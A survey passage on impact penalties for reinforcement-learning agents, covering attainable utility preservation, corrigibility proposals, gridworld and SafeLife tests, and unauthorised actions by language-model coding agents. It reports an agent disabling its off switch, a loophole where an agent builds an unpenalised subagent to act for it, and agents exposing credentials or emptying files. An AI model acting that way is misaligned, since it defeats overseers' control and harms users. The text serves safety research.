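| Work carefully | 0.5 | 0.4 |
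| Work fast and cause damage | 1.0 | 0.7 |

The agent does nothing if the weight is above about 1.43 and causes damage if it is lower. The careful plan is not best at any weight, because it earns less reward per unit of penalty than the damaging plan. If its penalty were 0.2, the careful plan would be best at any weight between 1 and 2.5. Lowering the weight gradually is therefore safe only if harmful plans have a much larger penalty than careful ones.

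In their work on future tasks, Krakovna and colleagues chose the highest penalty weight that still let the agent complete its task. For relative reachability, they tried several weights and kept the one that scored best on a measure of the designers' true preferences. Choosing the weight by that measure is reasonable for testing whether a penalty can work at all, but designers who had such a measure could use it as the reward.

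Some environments may have no suitable penalty weight. In a chaotic system such as the weather, any movement eventually changes a great deal. Lindner and colleagues argue that a high weight would then stop the agent from acting, while a low one might allow serious harm, because the penalty is about the same for a hurricane as for an unimportant change in the weather.

Armstrong and Levinstein try to avoid this problem by counting only changes that are predictable in advance. An agent that makes a voter's breakfast does not have a high impact in their sense, even if the election is so close that the breakfast could decide it. But an agent that predicts better can foresee more of its effects, so it is penalised for more of them. Lindner and colleagues therefore expect the pressure towards inaction to grow with the agent's ability.

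### Changes the penalty doesn't measure

All three designs measure what one agent could achieve. Stuart Armstrong later pointed out that the agent can therefore make very large changes to the world without a penalty, as long as its own attainable values stay the same. This is the main theoretical objection to these methods, and it is especially serious if the agent can build another machine, or "subagent", to pursue the assigned goal without a penalty.

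The subagent affects the first agent's attainable value for an auxiliary goal only through what it would do if the first agent switched to that goal. It could be designed not to interfere if the first agent ever pursued an auxiliary goal, and to act without restriction otherwise. Building it would then leave the attainable values unchanged. With a step-by-step baseline, the first agent can remain inactive from then on without penalty while the subagent acts on its behalf.

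This loophole requires the first agent to give up some control over the subagent. If it could order the subagent to pursue any auxiliary goal, its attainable values would usually rise, and AUP would penalise the increase. This requirement narrows the loophole, but a powerful subagent that nobody controls may be more dangerous than one that follows orders.

To use the loophole, an agent must also be able to design such a machine and predict its effects. A simple warehouse robot can't do this, so AUP could still be useful for it. For highly capable agents, designers would need another safeguard. They could measure what happens to the world regardless of which machine causes it, as in Armstrong and Levinstein's first proposal, but that would bring back the problem of an agent that avoids almost all action. Alternatively, they could require every machine the agent builds to follow the same rules.

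### Proposals from 2025 and 2026

*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) stays close to the original designs, except that the auxiliary values come from imagined situations. Before it acts, the agent estimates the consequences of its actions in these situations. Its penalty is the average of the negative changes in these estimates, compared with doing nothing at that step. Because the penalty covers only losses, it would not stop an agent from avoiding shutdown in Turner and colleagues' example.

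*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* keeps AUP's formula but replaces the Q-values with scores from any set of overseers, such as smaller language models. The agent chooses the action with the highest value of

$$U(s,a) - \lambda_t \sum_i \left|q_i(s,a) - q_i(s,a_0)\right|$$

where U is the agent's own score, $q_i$ is the score from overseer i and $a_0$ is a safe default action. This makes the method usable where nobody can compute attainable values. It also adjusts the weight automatically. After each step, someone observes a loss $\ell_t$ between 0 and 1, and the weight changes according to

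$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta(\ell_t - \alpha)$$

where α is the rate of violations the designers will accept and η sets the size of the adjustment. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.1, a violation with a loss of 1 raises the weight by 0.095, and each safe step lowers it by 0.005. It takes 19 safe steps to cancel out one violation.

The average loss after n steps is at most

$$\alpha + \frac{(\bar\lambda - \lambda_0)/\eta + 1}{n}$$

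where $\lambda_0$ is the initial weight and $\bar\lambda$ is a weight high enough to make the agent always choose the default. If these are 0 and 2, the limit after 1,000 steps is 7.1%. This holds for any sequence of situations, which AUP with a fixed weight can't promise.

The guarantee requires the default action to be harmless and every other action to change at least one overseer's score. An action that every overseer scores the same as the default receives no penalty, just as AUP misses changes that don't affect the agent's abilities. The formula counts differences in either direction, so it also penalises an action that every overseer considers safer than the default. The paper acknowledges that controlling a long-run rate is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes, where even one violation would be too many.

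Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, makes low impact one of the ranked priorities of a corrigible agent, meaning one that lets people correct it or switch it off. The agent has five utility functions, which in order of priority reward it for waiting for human approval, keeping its off switch working, telling the truth, having a low impact and doing its task. The weights on these functions are far enough apart that success at the task can't make up for violating a safety priority. For example, if task utility lies between −1 and 1 and an irreversible action scores −0.1 for impact, the weight on low impact must be more than 20 times the weight on the task.

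Nayebi also adapts AUP to an agent that can't observe everything. Suppose there are k auxiliary functions. Write $m_i$ for the agent's estimate of function $u_i$ before an action and $m'_i$ for its estimate afterwards. The penalty is the average change:

$$\frac{|m_1 - m'_1| + \dots + |m_k - m'_k|}{k}$$

An auxiliary function $u_i$ might be 1 if the off switch works and 0 if it doesn't. In this one-step version, the functions score states directly, so the penalty measures expected changes in the world instead of changes in long-term attainable value.

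Nayebi proves that, in a one-round game, every optimal policy waits for approval, keeps the off switch working and tells the truth. To prove that people also benefit, Nayebi assumes that the human overseer switches the agent off whenever they expect its action to be worse than stopping. Much of the safety therefore depends on the overseer judging each proposed action well.

A second theorem covers several rounds and allows for errors in what the agent has learned, but its conditions are very restrictive. Each safety margin must exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times the sum of the weights, with the task's weight multiplied by its largest possible utility. The margin for low impact can't exceed the fourth weight, which is less than a quarter of that sum. The discount factor γ must therefore be below 1/9, so the agent gives very little weight to the future. At such discount factors, the limit on the probability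 of failure also contains a factor that exceeds 400 million after ten rounds. Unless the errors are extremely small, the theorem guarantees little about long tasks.

Nayebi requires any subagent that an agent creates to inherit the same five utility functions. This would close Armstrong's loophole if the designers could recognise every case of creating an agent. That is easy in the model, which has an explicit "spawn" action. In practice, it may be unclear whether writing a script or giving instructions to another system counts as creating an agent. Nayebi also proves that no general procedure can determine whether an arbitrary agent, such as one that attackers have modified, will ever break the rules, although checking a limited number of steps is feasible.

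*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) criticises AUP and the future-task method for protecting the agent's own options. It instead starts with a constraint on harm to whoever is in the agent's care, and a separate objective chooses among the actions that satisfy the constraint. Under a penalty, a large enough reward can justify any amount of harm, which a constraint prevents. Krakovna and colleagues had preferred a penalty because a strict rule against irreversible changes would stop an agent from breaking eggs for an omelette, however much people wanted one. A constraint on harm to people would allow the omelette, but someone would have to define harm, which the general penalties were meant to avoid.

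## Did protecting random goals prevent damage in experiments?

The first tests of AUP used gridworlds, small boards on which an agent moves one square at a time. These worlds have only dozens of states, so an agent can learn its attainable value for each auxiliary goal by trying everything many times. The researchers chose the auxiliary goals at random and checked whether the agent would still avoid damage that its assigned reward did not penalize.

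### Five small worlds

In *Conservative Agency*, Turner and colleagues used five gridworlds, each with one possible mistake. In Options, the direct route to the goal pushes a crate into a corner, and it can't be moved out. In Damage, the agent can bump into a person who paces across its path. In Correction, the agent shuts down after two steps unless it disables its off switch. In Offset, the mistake is to rescue a vase from a conveyor belt and then put it back. In Interference, the mistake is to block a pallet that is moving towards a person.

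The agent received a reward of 1 for reaching a goal square, or for saving the vase in Offset. If it made the mistake, the researchers subtracted 2 from its score, but the agent never saw this penalty. An agent that reached the goal therefore scored 1 if it avoided the mistake and −1 if it didn't. In Correction, the agent could reach the goal only by disabling the switch, so the best it could do was accept shutdown and score 0.

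By default there were 30 auxiliary goals, each of which gave every state a random number between 0 and 1. The agent learned the attainable value of each goal over 6,000 attempts of up to 20 steps, moving at random in the first 4,000. The full version of AUP then used a perfect model of the world to plan nine steps ahead. A simpler version had no model and looked only one step ahead. The remaining versions each changed one design choice.

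| Method | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Full AUP | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| AUP without a model | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, baseline is the starting state | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| AUP, baseline is never having acted | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
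| AUP, counting only losses | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Relative reachability | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |

Offset and Interference test for bad incentives that a penalty can create. The ordinary agent passed both because it had no penalty to reduce, so AUP's improvement over it came from the other three worlds. Every penalty in the table prevented the damage in Options and Damage. The choice of baseline and whether the penalty counted gains mattered only in the remaining worlds, where agents failed in the ways the theory predicts. For example, the agent that compared everything with the starting state blocked the pallet.

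The table doesn't show that protecting random goals works better than protecting reachability. Turner and colleagues attributed relative reachability's failures to its baseline and to its counting only losses. They expected it to pass all five tests if it used AUP's choices for both.

More surprisingly, protecting about five random goals was enough in Options, although none of them singled out the crate. If attainable values for different goals were unrelated, the researchers would have had to draw an enormous number of goals before one happened to resemble "don't wedge the crate". They concluded that many goals lose attainable value together.

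The method needed suitable settings. In Options, it worked best with a discount factor of about 0.996. With a much lower discount factor, the auxiliary goals depended mostly on the agent's immediate surroundings, so even an ordinary step brought a large penalty. With one closer to 1, the agent had trouble learning the auxiliary values. If the penalty's weight was too small, the agent still wedged the crate.

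### Could the agent still do other things?

Passing these tests shows that an agent avoided one mistake the researchers had in mind, but it doesn't directly show that the agent could still achieve other goals. Turner and colleagues measured that ability in 2022 by returning to Options and Damage with 1,000 random goals that the agent had not used in training. The agent acted for ten steps without knowing the goal, then pursued it as well as possible. The researchers compared its total reward with that of an ordinary agent in the same position.

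In Options, the AUP agent did better on 78% of the new goals, and its average advantage across all the new goals was 15.6. In Damage, it did better on only 49%, and its average advantage was 1.2. With the discount factor Turner and colleagues used, total reward could not exceed 250, so these advantages are about 6% and 0.5% of the maximum. They could not explain why the two worlds differed.

The advantage was far larger for a goal that rewarded reaching the goal square and punished the side effect, at 472 in Options and 495 in Damage. Turner and colleagues were not surprised, because they had designed AUP to pass these tests. A typical random goal loses little when a few good states disappear because many others remain, while this goal depended heavily on avoiding one mistake. For the exact opposite goal, which rewarded the damage, the AUP agent was behind by only 2 in Options and 20 in Damage,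 because it could still cause the damage once it learned that someone wanted it.

Another result makes the success harder to interpret. When Turner and colleagues removed the absolute value from the penalty, so that gains and losses could cancel, the agent behaved exactly as before. Taken literally, the new formula penalizes a net gain in ability and rewards a net loss, so it should, if anything, have made wedging the crate more attractive. Something other than protecting random goals may have contributed to the good behaviour in these two worlds.

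### Results for the future-task method

Krakovna and colleagues tested their future-task bonus in their own gridworlds. Each possible later task was to reach a particular state, and the agent estimated its bonus from a random sample of ten tasks. In Sushi, the conveyor-belt restaurant, the agent should not take the diner's dish. In Vase, the direct route breaks a vase. In Box, the agent has to push a box out of its way, either into a corner or to one side. The last two worlds are puzzles in which the agent collects coins and may trap two or three boxes against the walls.

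The table gives the average number of mistakes per attempt at the end of training. The exact method calculated the value of each later task separately, while the approximate method used one neural network to estimate them all.

| Bonus | Sushi | Vase | Box | Two boxes | Three boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| For being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
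| Future tasks, no baseline, exact | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Out of memory |
| Future tasks with baseline, exact | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Out of memory |
| Future tasks with baseline, approximate | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The bonus for being able to return to the start was useless in Box and in the coin puzzles, where finishing the task always required an irreversible step. The future-task bonus still distinguished better ways to move the boxes from worse ones. Without a baseline, it made the agent take the sushi, as the theory predicted.

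The exact method made no mistakes with a baseline, but it ran out of memory on a puzzle with three boxes. The approximate method could handle that puzzle and reduced the average number of trapped boxes from three to about one, but the puzzle's world was still tiny.

### A world with billions of states

Wainwright and Eckersley (2019), in *SafeLife 1.0*, built a much harder test world based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are alive or dead. At each step, a cell lives, dies or comes to life depending on how many of its neighbours are alive, so a small change can spread far. In SafeLife, an agent walks through the grid and can create or destroy cells next to it. Cells in the eight squares around the agent stay frozen, so it can disrupt a moving pattern just by walking past.

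In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner and colleagues trained agents on four SafeLife tasks. Three rewarded the agent for keeping grey cells in marked areas, and one rewarded it for removing red cells. None of the rewards depended on the green cells, which stood for everything people might want left alone.

To score side effects, the researchers compared where the green cells were at the end of an attempt with where they would have been if the agent had done nothing. The score reflects how many cells would have to move, and how far, to turn one arrangement into the other. A perfect score is 0, and disturbing one green pattern typically adds about 4.

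SafeLife has billions of states, so an agent could never learn goals that assigned a separate random reward to each state. Instead, the researchers generated a single auxiliary goal from what the agent saw and trained the agent in three phases.

1. For 100,000 steps, the agent acted at random and collected images of the game. The researchers used them to train an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an image and then tries to reconstruct it. This one compressed each image to a single number, which became the auxiliary reward.
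2. For the next million steps, the agent learned Q-values for that reward.
3. For the final 3.9 million steps, the agent learned its assigned task with the AUP penalty. The penalty's weight rose gradually from 0.001 to 0.1, because an agent that faces a heavy penalty too early may learn to do nothing.

No one chose the auxiliary goal for its meaning, and it is unclear what the single number represented.

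The researchers mainly compared against PPO, a standard learning algorithm, trained on the assigned reward alone. They also tested DQN without a penalty. Another condition replaced the autoencoder with a random projection, which takes a randomly weighted sum of the pixels in a shrunken image. The last used a simple state-change penalty for every cell that differed from its starting state.

| Task | AUP's side effects, as a share of PPO's | AUP's reward, compared with PPO's | State-change penalty, compared with AUP |
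|---|---|---|---|
| Add grey cells, easy version | 27.8% | Higher | Also few side effects, less reward |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same | Fewer side effects, less reward |
| Add grey cells among more green cells | 63% | Lower | Fewer side effects, less reward |
| Add grey cells while new yellow cells keep appearing | 39% | 111% | Usually no reward at all |

These figures mean that for every ten green patterns PPO disturbed, AUP disturbed roughly three, seven to eight, six and four in the four tasks, respectively. AUP reduced damage in all four tasks, but by very different amounts, and in one it also earned less reward.

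The 27.8% figure is probably too favourable as a summary. It comes from the only task on which the researchers tuned their settings. In a separate set of runs on the same task with the same settings, the method produced just over half of PPO's side effects and earned 98% of its reward. The results varied with the levels the program happened to generate.

In the main comparison, the researchers trained and tested each agent on the same eight levels. In separate runs, they varied the number of levels, and some runs used a new level for every attempt. Side effects tended to increase with the number of levels, but even the worst AUP setting had fewer than PPO.

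The state-change penalty did well on side effects because in the first three tasks, little changes unless the agent changes it, so a penalty for altered cells is close to the hidden score. In the fourth task, new cells kept appearing by chance, and the penalty counted changes the agent hadn't made. The agent wandered about and usually earned no reward. AUP was more useful there because it compared each action with doing nothing. It also gave only small penalties for moves the agent could easily reverse, such as shifting a crate, which may explain why it earned more reward than the state-change penalty in every task.

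### One goal or eight?

The random projection clearly helped only in the fourth task, where it removed 48% of PPO's side effects and matched AUP's reward. This result is uncertain, because the paper also describes the random projection as doing extremely poorly on that task. It made no difference in the task of removing red cells. So an arbitrary goal was not always enough, and the structure the autoencoder found in the images seems to have mattered.

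Turner and colleagues also varied the number of auxiliary goals in the easy task. They expected more random goals to reduce side effects in SafeLife, as they had in the gridworlds, but one goal worked well while four or eight worked poorly. The penalty is an average over the goals, so adding goals doesn't in itself increase it. The researchers had no explanation and called for better ways to interpret what the auxiliary networks had learned.

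This comparison is less informative than it seems, because the autoencoder compressed each image to one number regardless of how many goals were used. As the paper describes the method, the additional goals were therefore that same number or multiples of it, each with its own separately trained network. The experiment shows that adding networks didn't help, but it doesn't test whether more varied goals would have.

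In other runs, the autoencoder compressed each image to as many as 64 numbers, and the auxiliary goal was a random combination of them. Side effects mostly increased when the autoencoder used more numbers. These goals were also harder for the agent to learn, so the poor results may have come from inaccurate Q-values rather than the goals themselves. One of the paper's reviewers made the same point about an earlier draft.

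### Did the penalty act as a training aid?

Wainwright and Eckersley had expected that avoiding side effects would always reduce reward. A penalty can't increase the assigned reward earned by an agent that already acts optimally. AUP earned more of that reward than PPO in two tasks, so PPO had not found the best policy in those tasks.

Turner and colleagues suggested that the penalty had also guided learning, much as a bonus for progress can. In the easy task, PPO took about two million steps to level off. AUP began its final phase at 1.1 million steps and overtook PPO by 2.8 million, after only 1.7 million steps of training on the task. This would be surprising, because designers normally need to know the task to design a helpful bonus, and the auxiliary goal here had nothing to do with the task.

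If the explanation is right, some of the reduction in side effects might come from better training. An agent that finishes sooner has less time to disturb anything, and in the fourth task AUP's attempts were 67% as long as PPO's. But shorter attempts can't account for the whole reduction, because AUP also had fewer side effects in the task with more green cells, where its attempts lasted about 780 steps and PPO's about 472.

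NeurIPS, the machine learning conference that accepted the paper, published the reviews of the submitted draft. One reviewer called the work highly significant but only a proof of concept. Another noted that several of the main results overlapped heavily, so it was unclear how much AUP's advantage mattered in practice. A third doubted that the method would transfer easily to realistic settings, which may have no obvious way to do nothing and may not allow a long period of random exploration. Random exploration is a particular problem for a safety method, because a robot that has to act at random before it can learn what to protect may break things in the meantime.

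### Tests since 2020

Later experiments have used parts of the method without repeating the SafeLife study on a larger scale. *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) also used SafeLife and tested agents on levels they had not trained on. But it trained a separate safety agent on the game's measure of side effects, which random goals were supposed to make unnecessary.

Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism*, tested a penalty built from random rewards, again in small grids. Their agent walks to a goal past large water vats, which it can smash to take a shortcut. In the simplest version, an ordinary agent left 3.8% of the vats intact, and the penalty raised this to 99.5%.

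In another version, a person is trapped inside the vat. The ordinary agent freed the person 98.7% of the time, but only because the vat was in its way. With the penalty, the rescue rate fell to 0.3%, because the penalty protected the vat even when someone was trapped inside. The rate rose to 99.8% when Tong and colleagues added a second term that rewarded the agent for improving the person's situation, which the agent imagined from its own experience.

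*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* directly tests AUP on a 10-by-12 grid. The agent crosses a landscape inhabited by eight species whose numbers rise and fall with the seasons. The researchers chose the auxiliary goals by hand, and each goal is to avoid harming one of the species. With a fixed penalty weight, 22.5% of the agent's steps caused harm and its total reward was 62. With a weight that adjusted to recent harm, 22.9% of steps caused harm and the total reward was 70. These results support adjusting the weight, but the experiment did not test whether random goals prevent damage.

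No published test appears to have used random auxiliary goals in a world larger than SafeLife or with a language-model agent. The positive results show that the idea can work in games, so it is still unknown whether it would work for the systems people now use.

### Damage by language-model agents

Recent benchmarks measure side effects in more realistic work, but they don't test AUP. In the office tasks of *Task Success Is Not Enough*, the rate of unauthorised changes ranged from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus. The models' ability to complete the tasks did not explain the difference. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 both met about 88% of the goals, but GPT-5.4 made unauthorised changes in 7.5% of runs and DeepSeek V3.2 in 23.9%. Such changes were about twice as common when the relevant items were linked, for example in an email thread or across an email and a support ticket.

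How often coding agents exceed a request depends heavily on how the test is written. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) tested Claude Code on pairs of harmless tasks that differed only in whether the prompt stated what the agent was allowed to do. The agent never went beyond the request when the prompt stated this, but did so in 17.1% of cases when it didn't. *SNARE* (2026) found unauthorised actions in 19.5% of tasks across combinations of four coding agents and five models. In one example, agents asked only to migrate a database also exposed its login details. The researchers generated the scenarios to bring out such behaviour, so everyday rates could be much lower.

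The highest rates come from Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *VeriHarm-Bench*. Models including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 completed 95% of the tasks on average, but only 37% without causing the harm each test checked for. Chen and colleagues altered coding tasks until a weaker agent completed them while causing harm, then selected 150 of the 1,046 tasks they found, so these rates don't estimate how often agents cause harm in ordinary use. The benchmark does show that stronger models often make the same mistakes as the weaker agent, even when they do what the user asked.

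In one of these tasks, the user wants a script that adds the contents of one file to another and doesn't add them again if it runs twice. The agent meets this requirement by emptying the first file. AUP could in principle discourage this, because emptying the file makes the agent less able to do any later task that needs the original contents. It would help much less with a reply to the wrong customer or a leaked password, because those mistakes can do serious harm without changing the agent's ability to pursue its auxiliary goals.

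## Does learning one task make an agent better or worse at others?

Training on one task can change how well an agent does at another, even when the other task's attainable value stays the same. Studies using video games and simulated robots have found large effects in both directions. In one study, adding extra reward functions more than doubled the speed of learning. In another, an agent trained on one simple task could not then learn a second task that it could have learned easily from scratch.

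### Reusing old policies

Transfer is easiest to analyse when the world stays the same and only the reward changes. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, describe each reward as a weighted sum of shared features:

$$r = w_1\phi_1 + w_2\phi_2 + \dots$$

The features φ record what happens in a step, such as how much an animal eats and drinks. The weights w set how much each feature counts toward the current goal. When the animal gets thirsty, the weight on water rises, but the route to the river stays the same.

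For each policy it has learned, the agent stores successor features, written $\psi^\pi(s,a)$. These are the discounted totals of each feature that it can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows policy π. The value of that plan under any goal is then

$$Q^\pi_w(s,a) = w \cdot \psi^\pi(s,a)$$

An agent that knows the new weights can therefore work out how well an old policy would serve a new goal without trying it again. It chooses its actions by generalised policy improvement, which means checking every action in combination with every stored policy and taking the action with the highest value:

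$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_a \max_i Q^{\pi_i}_w(s,a)$$

Barreto and colleagues prove that if the stored values are exact, the resulting policy does at least as well as every old policy, whatever state the agent starts from. If the values are wrong by up to ε, the resulting policy may do worse than the best old policy, but by at most 2ε/(1 − γ).

Suppose a robot can pick up one can and one sheet of paper per step, and the discount factor is 0.9. It has learned one policy for collecting cans, with weights (1, 0), and another for collecting paper, with weights (0, 1). It can now enter only one of three rooms. Under the new goal, a can is worth 0.6 and a sheet of paper 0.4. The table shows each room's discounted totals and their value under that goal.

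| Room | If it then follows the can policy | If it then follows the paper policy |
|---|---|---|
| Cans only | 9 cans, 0 paper: 5.4 | 0 cans, 0 paper: 0 |
| Paper only | 0 cans, 0 paper: 0 | 0 cans, 9 paper: 3.6 |
| Mixed | 7 cans, 4 paper: 5.8 | 4 cans, 7 paper: 5.2 |

The can policy would enter the first room and the paper policy the second. With generalised policy improvement, the robot enters the mixed room, which neither old policy would have entered, and earns at least 5.8. If the best plan collects 6 of each in the mixed room, for a value of 6.0, the robot loses at most 0.2 by reusing the old policies instead of training again.

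The method can overlook plans that need several unfamiliar steps. If the mixed room were behind a second door that neither old policy would open, the stored totals would give the robot no reason to go through the first door.

Barreto and colleagues also limit how much the agent can lose compared with the best policy for the new goal:

$$\text{loss} \le \frac{2}{1-\gamma}\left(\phi_{\max}\, d + \varepsilon\right)$$

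Here d is the distance between the new weights and the nearest weights for which the agent has an optimal policy, and $\phi_{\max}$ is the largest length of the feature vector. In the example, $\phi_{\max}$ is about 1.41 and d is about 0.57, so with exact values the limit is 16. No policy could earn more than 10, so a limit of 16 guarantees nothing, even though the actual loss is small. For a goal with weights (0.95, 0.05), d is 0.07 and the limit is 2. The guarantee is therefore useful only for goals close to one the agent has already learned. An agent could cover a whole range of goals by learning policies for goals spread across that range, but the number of policies it needs grows quickly with the number of features.

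In the main experiment, an agent moved through four rooms, picking up or avoiding three types of object on its way to a target. The value of each type changed every 20,000 steps, creating a sequence of 250 tasks. Successor features earned more than twice the average reward of an earlier method for reusing policies, which earned about twice as much as ordinary Q-learning.

Barreto and colleagues then trained a simulated robot arm to reach 4 of 12 targets, and it got better at reaching the other 8 as well. However, they had supplied the distance to each of the 12 targets as a feature, so the agent didn't have to discover what the tasks had in common. A follow-up, *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2018), extends the guarantees to rewards that the features can't express exactly.

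A universal value function is a single network that takes a state and a description of a goal, and estimates the state's value for that goal. Because all goals share the network, experience with one can improve its estimates for others, but can also make them worse. With successor features, the agent can avoid this damage because it stores a separate set of predictions for each old policy.

### Extra rewards as a training aid

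In the SafeLife experiments, an arbitrary auxiliary goal may have helped an agent learn its main task. Other researchers were already adding goals for this purpose. A neural network turns what the agent observes into internal features, known as its representation, then combines them to choose actions or predict value. If several goals share a representation, training on one can improve the features available for the others.

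*Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks* (Jaderberg, Mnih and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a baby that wants to see as much red as possible. The baby would learn to bring red objects closer, to move towards them and to cry until its parents fetched them. These skills would also help with many other goals.

The UNREAL agent learned a separate policy for each part of its field of view, aimed at changing the image there as much as possible. It never acted on these policies and used them only to train the layers they shared with the main policy. The agent also learned to predict its next reward and reused stored experience to improve its value estimates.

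In a set of three-dimensional mazes, UNREAL averaged 87% of an expert human's score, compared with 54% for the same learning algorithm without the additions, and it learned about ten times faster. These figures measure the combined effect of the three additions, so they don't show how much the extra goals contributed. UNREAL also outperformed a version that learned to reconstruct images, which suggests that learning to control what it saw was more useful than learning to reproduce it.

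The extra goals can even be random. *On The Effect of Auxiliary Tasks on Representation Dynamics* (Lyle and Rowland, 2021) explains why random goals might help when rewards are rare. Until an agent finds a reward, the best prediction of value is zero everywhere. A network can learn to predict this by shrinking its features towards zero, which leaves it with few useful features to build on when the agent finally finds a reward. Random reward functions have values that differ from state to state, so to predict them the network must keep track of which states lead to which.

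Lyle and Rowland prove this for an idealised network with infinitely many random goals and a fixed final layer. They also show that this training produces a representation characterised by the best features for an unknown reward, if each state's reward is drawn independently from the same normal distribution. In tests on Atari games, random rewards helped most where the game's own rewards were rare, notably in *Montezuma's Revenge*. The researchers had not expected random rewards to improve results in games with frequent rewards, but they did in some. In *Seaquest*, they made learning unstable.

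*Proto-Value Networks* (Farebrother, Greaves and colleagues, 2023) trained a representation on random goals alone. Each goal gave a reward of 1 or 0 depending on how an untrained network responded to the game's image. From recorded play, the main network learned to predict how much of each reward a player would collect by pressing buttons at random. The researchers then trained an agent on the actual game using only a linear function of the resulting features. On several Atari games, this agent matched DQN, an established algorithm, after about four million interactions with the game's reward, a fraction of what DQN needs.

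### Scoring the same experience under several rewards

More recent work changes the main reward instead of inventing unrelated ones. A robot's reward usually combines several parts, such as speed, posture and energy use. In *Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Nauman, Cygan and Abbeel, 2026), the agent acts only to pursue its assigned reward, but it records each part of the reward separately, so during training it can recalculate what the same step would have earned under a different reward.

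About half of the training updates use the assigned reward, and the rest use alternative rewards. In one version, the researchers create the alternatives by multiplying the weight of each part of the assigned reward by a random number between 0.25 and 4. In the other, they use rewards from other tasks for the same body, so a robot learning to run also learns from the rewards for standing and walking. The network always receives a label for the reward in use, and performance dropped significantly when the researchers removed the label.

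On 23 simulated control tasks, the first version improved performance on the assigned reward by about 10%. The second version had a stronger effect on a simulated dog that learned several tasks together. The dog reached 80% of full performance after about 200,000 steps, 2.3 times faster than with the same multi-task system without the shared rewards. The method made each update about 10% slower but required no extra experience.

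The agent also became better at goals other than its assigned one. Nauman and colleagues tested three simulated bodies on goals such as a different running speed or standing height. The new agent scored an average of 0.58 on these goals, compared with 0.26 for an ordinary agent, although it had never acted in pursuit of them. The benefit was smaller for goals further from the assigned one.

### Learning before there is a goal

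An agent can also train without any reward. *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) defines the goal of zero-shot reinforcement learning as an agent that can solve any task in its environment after an initial training phase, with no further training or planning. Researchers call such an agent a behavioural foundation model.

Many of these agents learn what *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as the successor measure, the discounted time that a policy will spend in each part of the environment. Write $M^\pi(s,a,x)$ for the discounted number of visits to state x after action a in state s. The value of the policy under any reward r is then

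$$Q^\pi_r(s,a) = \sum_x M^\pi(s,a,x)\, r(x)$$

Turner and colleagues' definition of power uses the same product of visits and rewards, but here the agent has to learn the visits from data.

*Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) describes how such systems use what they have learned. In outline, the process has four steps.

1. Researchers collect recordings of behaviour without any rewards.
2. A network learns to predict where different policies lead. Each policy has a label, which is a short list of numbers.
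3. When someone supplies a reward function, the system scores recorded states with it and works out which label fits those scores best.
4. The agent follows the policy with that label.

The agent still won't necessarily be good at every goal. The network has to compress all possible futures into a limited number of features, so the agent may do well when rewarded for walking forwards but badly when rewarded for touching a particular bolt. The network also learns little about places missing from the recordings.

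Nauman and colleagues compared their method with forward-backward representations, a well-known zero-shot approach, on ten walking and running tasks. With only 500,000 steps of experience, the zero-shot agent did much worse than theirs on both the assigned reward and the alternatives. Zero-shot agents usually train on far more data, so the comparison shows only that preparing for every goal is a poor use of limited experience when the main goal is already known.

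Newer systems are simpler or need less retraining. *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction* replaces the difficult task of estimating long-run state visits with predicting a compressed version of the next state. Prediction alone failed because the features became too similar, much like the collapse Lyle and Rowland describe. Adding a term that kept the features distinct made the method competitive with more complex ones. *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* (2026) reports that researchers have extended these models to control humanoid robots, imitate a few demonstrations and adapt quickly to new tasks.

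*ABI* (November 2026) learns a single representation from each set of recordings and uses it to choose among actions that existing policies propose. Those policies stay frozen, so pursuing a new goal this way cannot erase what they have learned.

### When training reduces the ability to learn

If a network keeps training, it may forget an old task, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Its earlier learning may also make it worse at learning anything new, which they call loss of plasticity.

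Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, trained networks on a long series of image-recognition tasks to measure how learning many tasks affects the ability to learn new ones. In each task, a network learned to tell apart two kinds of object, such as cats and houses, then moved on to a new pair. The tasks didn't get harder on average, so a decline in accuracy on new pairs would show that the network was learning less well. Networks that reached up to 88% accuracy on early tasks did little better than a linear model by the 2,000th, and some did worse.

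The same problem appeared in a simulated ant that learned to walk using PPO. The researchers changed the friction of the floor every two million steps, so the ant had to adjust its gait. It walked well until the first change and got steadily worse after that. The goal stayed the same throughout, so changes in the world, and not only changes in reward, can cause the damage.

Even when the friction stayed constant, the ant improved for about three million steps and then got worse. By 20 million steps, it was failing every attempt. Most of the network's units had become dormant, meaning they contributed almost nothing to its output.

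Several common training techniques, including the optimiser Adam and dropout, worsened the loss of plasticity. Penalising large weights often helped, though in the ant it made the weights so small that the agent couldn't commit to good behaviour. The best remedy was continual backpropagation, which regularly resets a tiny fraction of the least-used units to random values. Combined with a slight penalty on large weights, it largely preserved the ant's ability to adapt.

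### When one task gets in the way of another

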